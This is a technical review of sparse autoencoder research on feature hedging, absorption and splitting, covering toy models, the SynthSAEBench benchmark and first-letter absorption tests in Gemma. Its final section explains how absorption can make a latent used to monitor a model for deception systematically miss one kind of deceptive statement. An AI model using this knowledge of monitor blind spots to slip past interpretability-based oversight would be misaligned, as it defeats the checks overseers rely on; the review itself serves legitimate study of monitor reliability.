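Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder directions in roughly the same way, so comparing the two directions is a poor way to detect it. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues describe hedging as a mismatch between these directions, and conclude that it can't explain their results in Pythia-160m because the median cosine between the two was 0.94. But a latent can hedge heavily and still have a cosine close to 1. The high cosine is some evidence against absorption in these latents, but almost no evidence either way about hedging.

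### Too few active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, a later paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend hedging to dictionaries that have enough latents but can't use enough of them at once. They prove that for a tied TopK SAE without biases, and orthogonal features whose strengths vary continuously, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error if some inputs contain more than K features. When the limit of K latents excludes an active feature, adding a little of that feature's direction to a latent that does fire recovers part of the missing reconstruction.

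This small addition should be positive, by the formula in the proof, whenever the two features occur together on such inputs, even if they are independent or anticorrelated overall. In the five-feature toy model, however, the mixing followed the sign of the correlation, probably because the trained SAEs had a decoder bias and the proof does not include one. The bias also makes the mixing depend on correlation instead of co-occurrence in the single-latent case.

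The two shortages can also occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on a toy model with 50 features. Inputs contained 11 features on average, of which 7.6 were among the 25 most frequent. The latents were cleanest when the cap on active latents was near 7.6, so a narrower dictionary needs a lower cap. Even at that cap, the latents contained parts of the rarer features, so the right cap can't make up for missing latents.

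A companion post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, treats width and L0 as two things an SAE can have too little of. Its toy model has 20 latents for 20 features, about five of which are active at a time. One feature is positively correlated with all the others. When capped at four active latents, the SAE had no latent dedicated to that feature and mixed it into the other 19 latents. With caps of six and eight, many latents were also wrong, but without this systematic pattern. The researchers recovered all 20 features by adding the reconstruction errors at caps of four and eight, with the error at eight weighted 20 times as heavily.

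In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers expects that the correct L0 should always help, so choosing L0 involves no trade-off between hedging and absorption, unlike choosing the width. But the correct L0 can be hard to reach in practice. In *Sparse but Wrong*, SAEs that began training with too low a cap on L0 still had many wrong latents after the researchers raised it to the correct value, while those that began with too high a cap recovered.

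Training won't necessarily find the lowest-loss solutions described above. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs while varying the degree of nesting, the sparsity penalty and the number of latents, and none recovered the full dictionary or merged features as predicted. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions were typically far from the true ones, with median best cosines of 0.5 to 0.7. The SAEs also used about ten times as many active latents as there were active features, so they resemble the toy models with too high an L0 more than those with too few latents. The runs covered only 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings, which leaves open whether stronger penalties or other numbers of latents would produce the predicted merging.

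## Large synthetic tests with known features

The toy models so far contain little superposition, and most contain none. A language model probably stores far more features than it has dimensions. Researchers have therefore tested SAEs on larger artificial data sets in which many features overlap but the true features are still known.

### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

The standard version of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start with random directions and push them slightly apart, after which the absolute cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

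Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which every parent has four exclusive children. More frequent features sit higher in the trees:

| Level | Features | Among the 4,096 most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 128 |
| Children | 512 | 512 |
| Grandchildren | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8,192 | 1,408 |
| Outside any tree | 5,504 | 0 |

The generator selects features by drawing a normally distributed number for each one and comparing it with a threshold set by the feature's rate. These numbers are weakly correlated between features, typically by about 0.05, positive or negative. The generator then applies the tree rules. A child's strength scales with its parent's, which keeps their ratio steadier and makes absorption easier.

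Target rates follow a power law, from 40% for the most frequent feature to 0.05% for the rarest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise the selection probabilities to compensate for nesting and exclusivity, but this correction can't fully work at these rates. If the power law is rescaled linearly to fit the two limits, the hundredth root has a target of 3.8% and each of its four children has a target of 1.5%. The children's targets add up to 6.0%, but because the children are mutually exclusive, their combined rate can't exceed their parent's. The generator selects each child on about 87% of the parent's occurrences and keeps one of those selected, so each child's actual rate is about 0.9%.

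As a result, this parent almost never occurs without one of its children. The same is true of most parents in the benchmark, apart from the most frequent roots. (This calculation ignores the weak correlations, but it gives the published figure of 34 active features per input, whereas the target rates add up to 59.) In the four-feature toy, the parent occurred alone on 80% of its inputs. A dictionary that fully absorbed a typical SynthSAEBench parent into its four children would hardly ever need the parent's own latent.

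### Scores and results

The benchmark has two main scores based on the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs decoder directions with feature directions one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. F1 measures how well each latent detects the feature closest to its decoder direction, combining precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

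Absorption can lower a latent's F1 without lowering its cosine. In the four-feature toy, the absorbed parent latent has a cosine of 1 but a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million inputs, using five random seeds per setting. They made the SAEs narrower than the list of features on purpose, since SAEs for language models probably are too. JumpReLU, one of the designs they compared, gives each latent a learned threshold below which it stays silent. The benchmark's documentation gives these averages:

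| SAE | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | MCC at L0 = 25 | Variance explained at L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The Matryoshka SAE has the best latents at L0 = 25, although BatchTopK and JumpReLU reconstruct the input slightly better. A fifth design, matching pursuit, has the best reconstruction but the lowest F1. Logistic regression trained directly on the activations with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.97, and none of the SAEs comes close. A linear readout can therefore extract the information from the activations.

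BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs do much better at an L0 of 20 than at 25, even though about 25 of the 4,096 most frequent features are active on an average input. The documentation attributes this to absorption, which is plausible because only about eight trees are active on average, and full absorption needs just one latent per active tree. Any extra latents would then mostly fire when they shouldn't.

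In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained SAEs with L0 from 15 to 45 on the same data. F1 fell steadily as L0 rose for every design except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. MCC rose slightly or levelled off. The Matryoshka peak near the true L0 also fits the absorption explanation, if that design absorbs less. But interference can also cause false firings, and neither score distinguishes between these causes.

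### The missing run without trees

The best way to measure the effect of hierarchy would be to remove it and change nothing else. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, the strength and rank of the correlations, the firing rates, the spread of feature strengths and the depth of the trees, but never removed the trees. The variants Chanin used change only the firing rates and the spread of strengths.

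Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that superposition and hierarchy overshadow this effect, but their runs can't show how much each contributes. Comparing nested and unnested features within one SAE wouldn't help either, because the 4,096 most frequent features all belong to trees. The features outside the trees are among the rarest in the benchmark, so an SAE of this width would probably miss them.

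The missing experiment would take little compute, since one SAE trains in about 20 minutes on a single GPU. The firing rates would need adjusting, because without the trees the same settings would activate about 59 features per input instead of 34, and any drop in quality could come from the extra active features.

The deeper-tree experiment addresses the worry that the Matryoshka SAE may have scored well partly because its sizes nearly match the top levels of the standard trees. It has to reconstruct the input with its first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, and the standard trees have 128 roots, 640 features in the first two levels and 2,688 in the first three. But it also had the highest F1 and MCC on trees with two children per parent and six levels below the root, where the match is looser.

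### The diffuse phase

Plascencia did vary the amount of nesting. The 200 SAEs described earlier, which neither recovered the dictionary nor merged features, came from a test with 256 features in random directions in a 64-dimensional space. The features form 128 pairs, and a setting γ determines what share of them are nested. An ordinary feature is present on 1 input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2. Each SAE has an L1 penalty, unit-length decoder directions and no decoder bias.

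The full plan has 165 combinations of γ, the penalty λ and the number of latents, with 20 random starts for each. Plascencia ran ten combinations under the set protocol, in which each of the 200,000 training updates uses all 262,144 inputs. A feature counts as matched if it has its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, and recovery requires all 256 features to be matched. Seven of the ten combinations give a good picture of the results:

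| Nested pairs | λ | Latents | Matched features | Median best cosine | Share of latents active | Density relative to true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.58 | 48% | 15× |
| Half | 0.0001 | 256 | 0% | 0.47 | 31% | 13× |
| Half | 0.001 | 256 | 0.1% | 0.57 | 30% | 13× |
| Half | 0.003 | 256 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 45% | 19× |
| Half | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.58 | 48% | 20× |
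| All | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.47 | 45% | 28× |
| Half | 0.001 | 512 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 23% | 10× |

Plascencia calls this combination of near-perfect reconstruction, poorly aligned latents and dense activity a diffuse phase. With no nesting, an average input contains only eight features but activates about 123 of the 256 latents. More latents are active than the space has dimensions, so the code isn't sparse in any useful sense.

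Plascencia doubled the number of updates for the best-aligned combination with 256 latents, but the median cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on random batches of 4,096 inputs was about 64 times faster and reached a similar result, so Plascencia used this method to cover the whole plan. None of the 3,300 SAEs trained this way recovered the dictionary or merged a pair either. A third of them had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features, but the other 2,200 had enough.

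### What the nesting setting changes

Across the full set of combinations, the highest share of matched features was 4.6% without nesting and 4.5% with every pair nested. The SAEs failed even without nesting, so nesting can't be the main cause of the failure. The similar results are only weak evidence that nesting is harmless, because the SAEs recovered too few features for the experiment to measure how much nesting harms a working SAE.

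The setting also makes the children rarer. An unnested feature occurs on 1 input in 32. A nested child occurs only when both its own draw and its parent's succeed, which happens on 1 input in 1,024, or about 256 times in the training data instead of 8,192. The slightly worse alignment at high γ could therefore come from rarity alone. Plascencia acknowledges this and proposes a control with matched frequencies.

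Another difficulty is that absorption would save little, because the parent usually occurs without the child. Two independent features that each occur on 1 input in 32 occur together on 1 in 1,024. Making the pair nested leaves this rate unchanged and only removes the inputs where the child occurs without the parent. The child is still absent from 97% of the inputs that contain the parent, compared with 80% in the four-feature toy.

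The definition of a merge is strict too. A latent counts only if it lies within 0.05 of a positive combination of two features and has a cosine of at most 0.9 with each of them. For orthogonal features, this excludes a child latent that has absorbed less than about 48% of the parent direction. Some of the partial absorption in the small toys therefore would not count, such as the run in which the child latent absorbed about 39%.

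### Why the small toys succeed

With independent features, the four-feature toy recovered all of them, whereas Plascencia's SAEs recovered almost none. The most obvious difference is interference. If k features of similar strength are active in d dimensions and have random directions, they add noise of about √(k/d) times that strength to any other feature's readout.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran another large test without any hierarchy or correlation, which makes a useful comparison:

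| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active features per input | Relative interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-feature toy | 4 | 50 | 0.4 | 0 (orthogonal) |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 |
| Plascencia, no nesting | 256 | 64 | 8 | 0.35 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 |

In Plascencia's data, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.54, and a feature that is present has a strength of at least 1. Noise alone would therefore give roughly 3% of the 248 absent features a reading above 1. This is about eight false detections per input, as many as there are real features. A negative bias could suppress the false detections, but it would also weaken or remove real features.

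The loss penalizes such errors heavily. Missing a single feature adds about 0.5 or more to the reconstruction error, whereas the whole L1 penalty for eight correctly read features is only 0.12 at the largest λ. An SAE can therefore double its total activation to improve the reconstruction and still lower its total loss. By this rough estimate, the diffuse solution probably has a lower loss than the true dictionary with an ordinary ReLU encoder.

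A hard cap on active latents would rule out such a dense solution, and Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that the type of sparsity matters a great deal. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, even though there was more interference than in Plascencia's data. But BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, using the more lenient standard of a cosine above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter limit on active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

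With a more realistic range of frequencies, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Recovery can therefore fail even when features are independent, if there are many of them, so a low recovery score on nested data isn't by itself evidence of absorption.

### The best dictionary and the trained dictionary

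An SAE can miss the true features because another dictionary has a lower loss, because its encoder can't estimate feature activations accurately, or because training stops at a poor solution. Levine's two-feature optimum concerns the first cause and assumes exact coding, so Plascencia's results don't contradict it. But they show that a prediction about the best dictionary can fail for trained dictionaries.

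*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* also studies the ideal case. One of its conditions for an optimal dictionary rules out any latent that turns on only when another is active, as a latent for a nested child would. SAEs trained on real networks met the conditions on their own training data, but failed them increasingly as the data became less similar to it. This suggests that the theory of ideal dictionaries is relevant to trained SAEs. But the conditions are necessary for a local optimum, not sufficient, so an SAE that meets them may not have found the best dictionary.

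There may not be a single best dictionary. Tang and colleagues show that, under their approximation, many solutions have zero loss if reconstruction is the only goal and there are more latents than features. In an example with four known features, an SAE reached almost zero loss with directions that matched none of those features. A sparsity penalty would rule out some of these solutions, but it can also favour absorption.

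In SynthSAEBench, better training and a better encoder closed much of the gap. The blog post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, repeatedly proposed and tested changes to a Matryoshka SAE. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching logistic regression, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The changes included lowering the cap on active latents during training and adding a step in which the encoder corrects its first estimate. A commenter reported an F1 of 0.989 after removing active latents that did not help the reconstruction.

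So neither hierarchy nor a shortage of latents prevents an SAE from detecting these features accurately. Their directions are harder to recover. Even when the researcher trained only a decoder and supplied the true activations of 4,096 features, MCC reached only about 0.87.

Hedging explains part of this shortfall. About 1,700 of the 4,096 most frequent features are grandchildren whose own four children are not among the 4,096. When one of these grandchildren is active, one of its children usually is too, each about a quarter of the time. The decoder with the lowest squared error therefore adds about a quarter of each child's direction to the grandchild's, which lowers the cosine to 1/√1.25, or 0.89. This would lower the average only to about 0.96, so something else must also lower the score.

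### What depends on the generator

In all these tests the features are linear directions, yet SAEs often failed to recover them despite good reconstruction. Whether or not the data are realistic, this shows that neither linear features nor a low reconstruction error guarantees that an SAE has found the features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, arguing that a design that fails on it has little hope of working on real language models. That would follow if the benchmark were easier than a language model in every respect, but nobody knows whether it is. They acknowledge that they cannot determine the correct number of features or levels of superposition, correlation and hierarchy. A real model might have less interference, or parent features that occur without their children far more often.

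The ranking of designs also depends on the data. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents in SynthSAEBench, but TopK did far better in Korznikov and colleagues' data, where features are independent. The two tests differ in much more than hierarchy, so this contrast can't show that hierarchy gives Matryoshka SAEs their advantage.

Repeatedly improving an SAE on one generator makes the problem worse. The researcher who ran the Claude experiment suspects that some gains are specific to SynthSAEBench and plans to test them on a range of synthetic models. Results on language models have been mixed so far. The extra encoder step seemed to break the SAE at the setting that worked best on the synthetic data, and at weaker settings any benefit was hard to distinguish from noise.

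## Absorption and splitting measured in language models

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they compare dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same activations, or choose a concept they can label on every input and check which latents respond to it.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, after comparing dictionaries of several sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from that work. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, which fired on letters, on digits and on encoded ASCII text.

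Leask and colleagues tested the hope that a large enough dictionary would reach a final set of features that split no further. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the smaller SAE had been missing that information, but if it rose, the smaller SAE already had the information and the inserted latent duplicated it.

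Widening a dictionary added missing information as well as dividing up the information already captured. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 latents of the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it.

Some of the remaining latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, so they did not form a tree. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two active at a time. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. "Blue square" has two parents, and colour and shape may be independent, so this kind of splitting does not require a hierarchy among the underlying features.

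They also trained a meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. It represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 latents. The "Einstein" latent broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given only descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five in 73% of cases. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving 45% that these shared parts did not capture.

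Absorption would produce a "starts with E" component inside an "Einstein" latent. But we can't tell from decoder directions whether a separate "starts with E" latent fails to fire on "Einstein". Testing that requires a concept whose occurrences are all known.

### First letters as a known parent

The first letter of a token is such a concept. A program can look it up for any token, and a token such as "short" always starts with the same letter. A latent for one token is therefore a child of the latent for its first letter. Chanin and colleagues also checked that Gemma 2 2B can name first letters. The model does this well for tokens of any length, so the information must be somewhere in its activations.

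Each prompt contains a few worked examples (T for "tartan", M for "mirth"), followed by a request for the first letter of another token, such as "dog". The researchers recorded the activations at that token and trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a simple classifier that uses one direction in the activations. They trained the probes on 80% of the tokens and ran all tests on the other 20%. They used the probe direction as a substitute for the true parent direction, which would be known in a toy model.

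The SAEs, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. For each letter, the researchers took the latent whose encoder direction best matched the probe. There were usually one or two obvious candidates, but no SAE equalled the probes' F1. At low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones, while at high L0 they fired on most of the right tokens and many wrong ones. The best average F1 came at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, although the best L0 varied by letter.

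A latent can fail to activate on tokens where its concept is present for many reasons, including a threshold that is too high. Establishing absorption also requires finding another latent that represents that concept on those tokens.

### How "short" loses its S

In one SAE for layer 3, with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects tokens starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

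Latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activations.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this component. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the logit for S fell relative to the average for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, its effect almost disappeared. This result is strong evidence for absorption in this case, because it rules out some other property of "short" as the reason latent 1085 matters.

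The absorbing latent in the toy models had a cosine of 0.71 with the parent, much higher than latent 1085's cosine of 0.12 with the probe direction. If the probe direction is the parent feature, everything else in latent 1085 is about eight times as strong as the letter. The L1 penalty then creates a stronger incentive for absorption. With unit-length decoders and a parent of strength 1, separate latents for the two parts would have a total activation of 9.27, compared with 8.33 for one combined latent. The difference is 94% of the parent's activation, whereas it would be 59% if parent and child were equally strong.

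It also makes absorption harder to see. Absorbing the letter tilts the decoder direction of the "short" latent by only about 7 degrees. The encoder of the letter latent needs to change just as little, since subtracting 0.12 of the child's direction is enough to stop it from activating on "short". This may be why *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that the encoder directions of parent and child latents in Gemma SAEs are nearly orthogonal.

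### The absorption rate

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first had to exclude ordinary splitting. If an SAE has separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", it isn't absorption when the lowercase latent doesn't fire on "Lake". They therefore trained classifiers for each letter on the best latent, the best two, and so on up to 15. Whenever an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split and added it to the letter's main latents. For the letter L in one SAE, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01.

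They then measured absorption as follows:

1. Find the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fires.
2. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer, using an approximation to switching it off.
3. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
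4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting examples. They report that any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, or any lead between 0.5 and 3.0, should work about equally well.

Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0, as one would expect if sparsity causes absorption. It varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. Most of these were JumpReLU SAEs, but absorption also occurred in L1 SAEs the researchers trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs for the Llama model. Splitting was also more frequent at low L0.

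The rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out partial absorption, because it counts a token only when the main latents do not activate at all. It also leaves out tokens on which several latents share the absorbed direction, because a single latent must dominate.

The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model copies the letter from the token's position to the position where it will give its answer. Switching off a latent at the original position then has almost no effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything.

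### The SAEBench version

*SAEBench* replaces the switching-off test with a calculation that works at every layer. For each token, it measures how much of the probe direction p each latent adds to the reconstruction, which is the latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with p. Let M be the total from the letter's main latents and A the total from the absorbing latents. The score for the token is

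A / (A + M)

if M falls short of the amount of p in the model's own activation, and 0 otherwise. The SAE's overall score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The SAEBench score includes partial absorption. In the toy experiment where the child latent supplied 0.78 of the parent direction, this score would be 0.78, whereas the original absorption rate would be 0.

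The tradeoff is a less specific test, because the settings published with the benchmark impose no minimum cosine with the probe, no minimum contribution, and no limit on the number of absorbing latents. Suppose the main latents supply 80% of the S direction and dozens of unrelated latents supply the rest through slight overlaps. The score is then 0.2, although no latent has absorbed anything. Superposition makes such overlaps unavoidable, so a high score with one dominant absorbing latent is much better evidence of absorption than the same score spread over many.

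With 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, L1 SAEs had worse absorption scores than all the other designs in the benchmark. Higher L0 reduced absorption. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. All SAEs had the same amount of training data, so the wider ones had less data per latent, which could explain some of the increase.

### Whether the score is reliable

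In a 2026 audit of SAEBench, Chanin checked whether its scores are stable when repeated, track the ground truth on synthetic data, and distinguish between SAEs during training. Two scores that measure the effect of switching off groups of latents failed badly, and even fell as training went on. The audit left out the absorption score because it measures one specific fault rather than overall quality, so the audit is not evidence for or against the absorption results.

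There are reasons to be cautious about small differences between SAE scores. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs, each trained from three random starts, only seven of 34 measures could distinguish them with confidence. The most reliable measure of concept detection used 113 data sets, while the older version used five. The absorption score relies on a single task with 26 letters, and the letters differ a great deal.

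*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares SAEs with transcoders, which predict a layer component's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the SAE had an absorption score of 36.3 out of 100 and the transcoder 28.6, with reported spreads of 20.2 and 13.3. At layer 18, the order was reversed, with 26.3 for the SAE and 53.3 for the transcoder, so these results don't support a general ranking of the two methods by absorption.

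A more basic problem is that a low score does not guarantee a good dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* applied a stricter form of the test to 36 Gemma SAEs. This version counts a token as absorbed if no main latent fires and another latent supplies at least 40% of the probe direction. The table also gives a simpler measure, the share of a letter's tokens on which only child latents fire. A child latent is any latent, other than the main ones, for which at least half of the tokens it fires on belong to the letter.

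| SAE | L0 | Absorbed tokens | Only child latents fire | Main latent fires when a child does | F1 of main latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 4% | 2% | 65% | 0.68 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 41% | 35% | 41% | 0.39 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 3% | 4% | 91% | 0.55 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0.19 |
| L1, 65,000 latents | 187 | 12% | 3% | 65% | 0.59 |

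The two 65,000-latent TopK SAEs at L0 40 and 160 show that absorption depends strongly on sparsity. At an L0 of 640, absorption disappears, but so does the letter latent. The latent that replaces it fires on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters. L1 SAEs with an L0 below about 50 also have low absorption, but because they barely represent the letter. Their main latents fire on as little as 9% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent represents the letter on the tokens they miss.

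In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) deleted the smallest half of Gemma 2 2B's weights and applied the original SAEs to the pruned model. The variance explained fell from 88% to 79%, but the average absorption score improved slightly, from 0.084 to 0.080. An absorption score therefore needs to be read alongside the latent's F1 and the reconstruction error.

### How the cap silences a parent latent

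In a TopK SAE, a parent latent does not fire if its encoder response is zero or negative, as in the δ proof, or if the response is positive but not among the K largest. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined tokens on which a child latent fired and the parent latent did not. With K = 20, the parent latent's response was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. So the encoder usually still detects the letter, but TopK discards the response because K other latents have larger ones.

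However, raising the cap K slightly on a trained SAE would seldom bring the parent latent back, because its median rank on these tokens was between 500 and 2,900 when K was 80 or more. The SAE has learned to rank the parent latent low whenever a child latent can represent the letter.

The same study also measures absorption without a probe direction, using the share of tokens on which only child latents fire. Across the TopK SAEs, this share had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based measure. The correlation was 0.993 when the researchers also chose the main latents without a probe, by comparing their average activation on tokens inside and outside the letter class. Unlike the hedging degree, this method still requires labels, but it could be applied to any concept with labelled parent and children.

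### Other models

Gupte and colleagues also measured absorption before deleting any weights. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAEBench score averaged 0.067 in layers 0–17 and 0.121 in layers 18–25, which the original absorption rate could not cover. Gemma 2 9B averaged 0.100. Mistral 7B scored much higher, at 0.429, but this comes from only three layers and from SAEs that a different group trained.

Absorption scores probably depend more on the SAEs than on the models. For Gemma 2 2B alone, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores from 24 to 36 out of 100 for its own SAEs, several times the average that Gupte and colleagues found with Gemma Scope. Model size also matters because a small model may not represent spelling well enough for the test to work. According to SAEBench, its absorption score is reliable only for models with at least 2 billion parameters. The Qwen and Llama models in the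 original study were smaller than that.

### Concepts other than spelling

Spelling is a convenient but unusual test case. Every token has exactly one first letter, so the token always implies the letter, and wide SAEs tend to have latents for individual tokens. A concept such as "dog" has less clear boundaries and less obvious subconcepts, so the rates measured for letters may not apply to it.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) extended the absorption test to families of concepts in GPT-2. They found less absorption in a redesigned SAE that assigns each feature a group of directions instead of one, although its reconstruction was worse. This indicates that absorption in ordinary SAEs is not limited to spelling features, but the comparison is better evidence about the two designs than about how common absorption is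 among concepts in general.

Dalili and Mahdavi explain splitting without a hierarchy, by proposing that some features seem to occupy several dimensions. In Mistral 7B, for example, the months lie roughly on a ring, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. An SAE has to cover the ring with separate directions. They selected 77 latents that respond to month names, and the 12 that contributed most to the months accounted for only 28% of the activation.

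They prove that the number of directions can grow without limit as the reconstruction improves. If a feature fills d dimensions and the SAE may use at most k < d latents for it, reconstructing inputs of length t to within an error ε takes at least

C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C doesn't depend on ε. For a full circle with one active latent at a time, a direct calculation gives 32 latents for an error of 10% of the radius and 63 for an error of 5%. With more latents allowed per input, four are enough for a perfect reconstruction (two axes, each with a positive and a negative direction). They also prove that, with activations optimised for each input, an L1 penalty favours adding directions even when the dictionary can already reconstruct the feature exactly.

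So splitting alone doesn't show whether a family of narrow latents comes from a tree of concepts, from combinations such as "blue square", or from a continuous feature that the SAE has cut into pieces.

Searching for latents that fire only when another latent fires is also an unreliable way to find hierarchical concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* ran this search on about 270,000 latents from the 36 Gemma SAEs. Some pairs made sense, such as latents for Reuters and CNN under one for news media. When the broader latent fired on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the tested pairs passed a check that the narrower concept was a kind of the broader one, but only 3% passed when it fired on more than 10%. Of the narrower latents, 87% were under a latent that broad. The search also can't find fully absorbed pairs, because an absorbed parent latent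 does not fire when its child does.

### When splitting is harmless

A finer description arguably isn't a mistake. Someone studying capitalisation would prefer separate latents for "l" and "L", and someone studying spelling can add them together. Leask and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their results and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

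This works as long as the pieces are few, are easy to find and together cover the whole concept, but there can be hundreds of them. In the 65,000-latent TopK SAE with an L0 of 40, a median of 579 latents per letter fired mostly on tokens that the letter's latent covered in the 4,000-latent SAE. Together, they covered only 75% of those tokens.

Another objection is that the model's feature may not be exactly "starts with S". In the Gemma SAEs, the latent that best covered a letter usually also fired on many tokens with that letter in second place. The latent for B fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and missed some Indonesian verbs starting with "ber", whose first letter the model encodes weakly. Only 5% of the 936 SAE-letter pairs had a latent that closely matched the letter. Some apparent errors therefore occur because the model's concept differs from the one being tested. This doesn't explain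 "short", because the probe finds the S there and the model relies on it.

Absorption misleads people when a parent latent looks complete. People usually interpret a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly, and "short" can't appear among them. Every input they see starts with S, so the label seems right. To find the gap, researchers have to collect S-words separately, including rare ones, and check which ones the latent misses.

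Chanin and colleagues say absorption matters for detecting behaviours such as bias and deception. Suppose a developer monitors a model for deception using a latent that seems to detect it. If the latent missed 5% of deceptive statements at random, it would miss all of four independent statements about six times in a million. If absorption caused the misses, the latent would miss one particular kind of deception every time. Accuracy on a general test set would look the same in both cases.

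Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter the model names by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This often worked with the best SAEs, but the averages obscured that the edit succeeded completely on some tokens and did nothing on others. It also worked better with the narrower SAEs. Absorption would explain this pattern, since switching off the "starts with S" latent can't remove the information about S that the "short" latent supplies, but the researchers did not test that explanation token by token.

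A linear probe avoids the problem when labelled examples exist, because its training doesn't reward it for ignoring "short". Chanin cites work in which logistic regression on the activations outperformed classifiers built on SAE latents, even with scarce data or noisy labels. If nobody has labelled the behaviour, a developer may have only the dictionary to work with. It is then safer to search for narrower latents that carry part of the suspected parent direction and monitor those as well.

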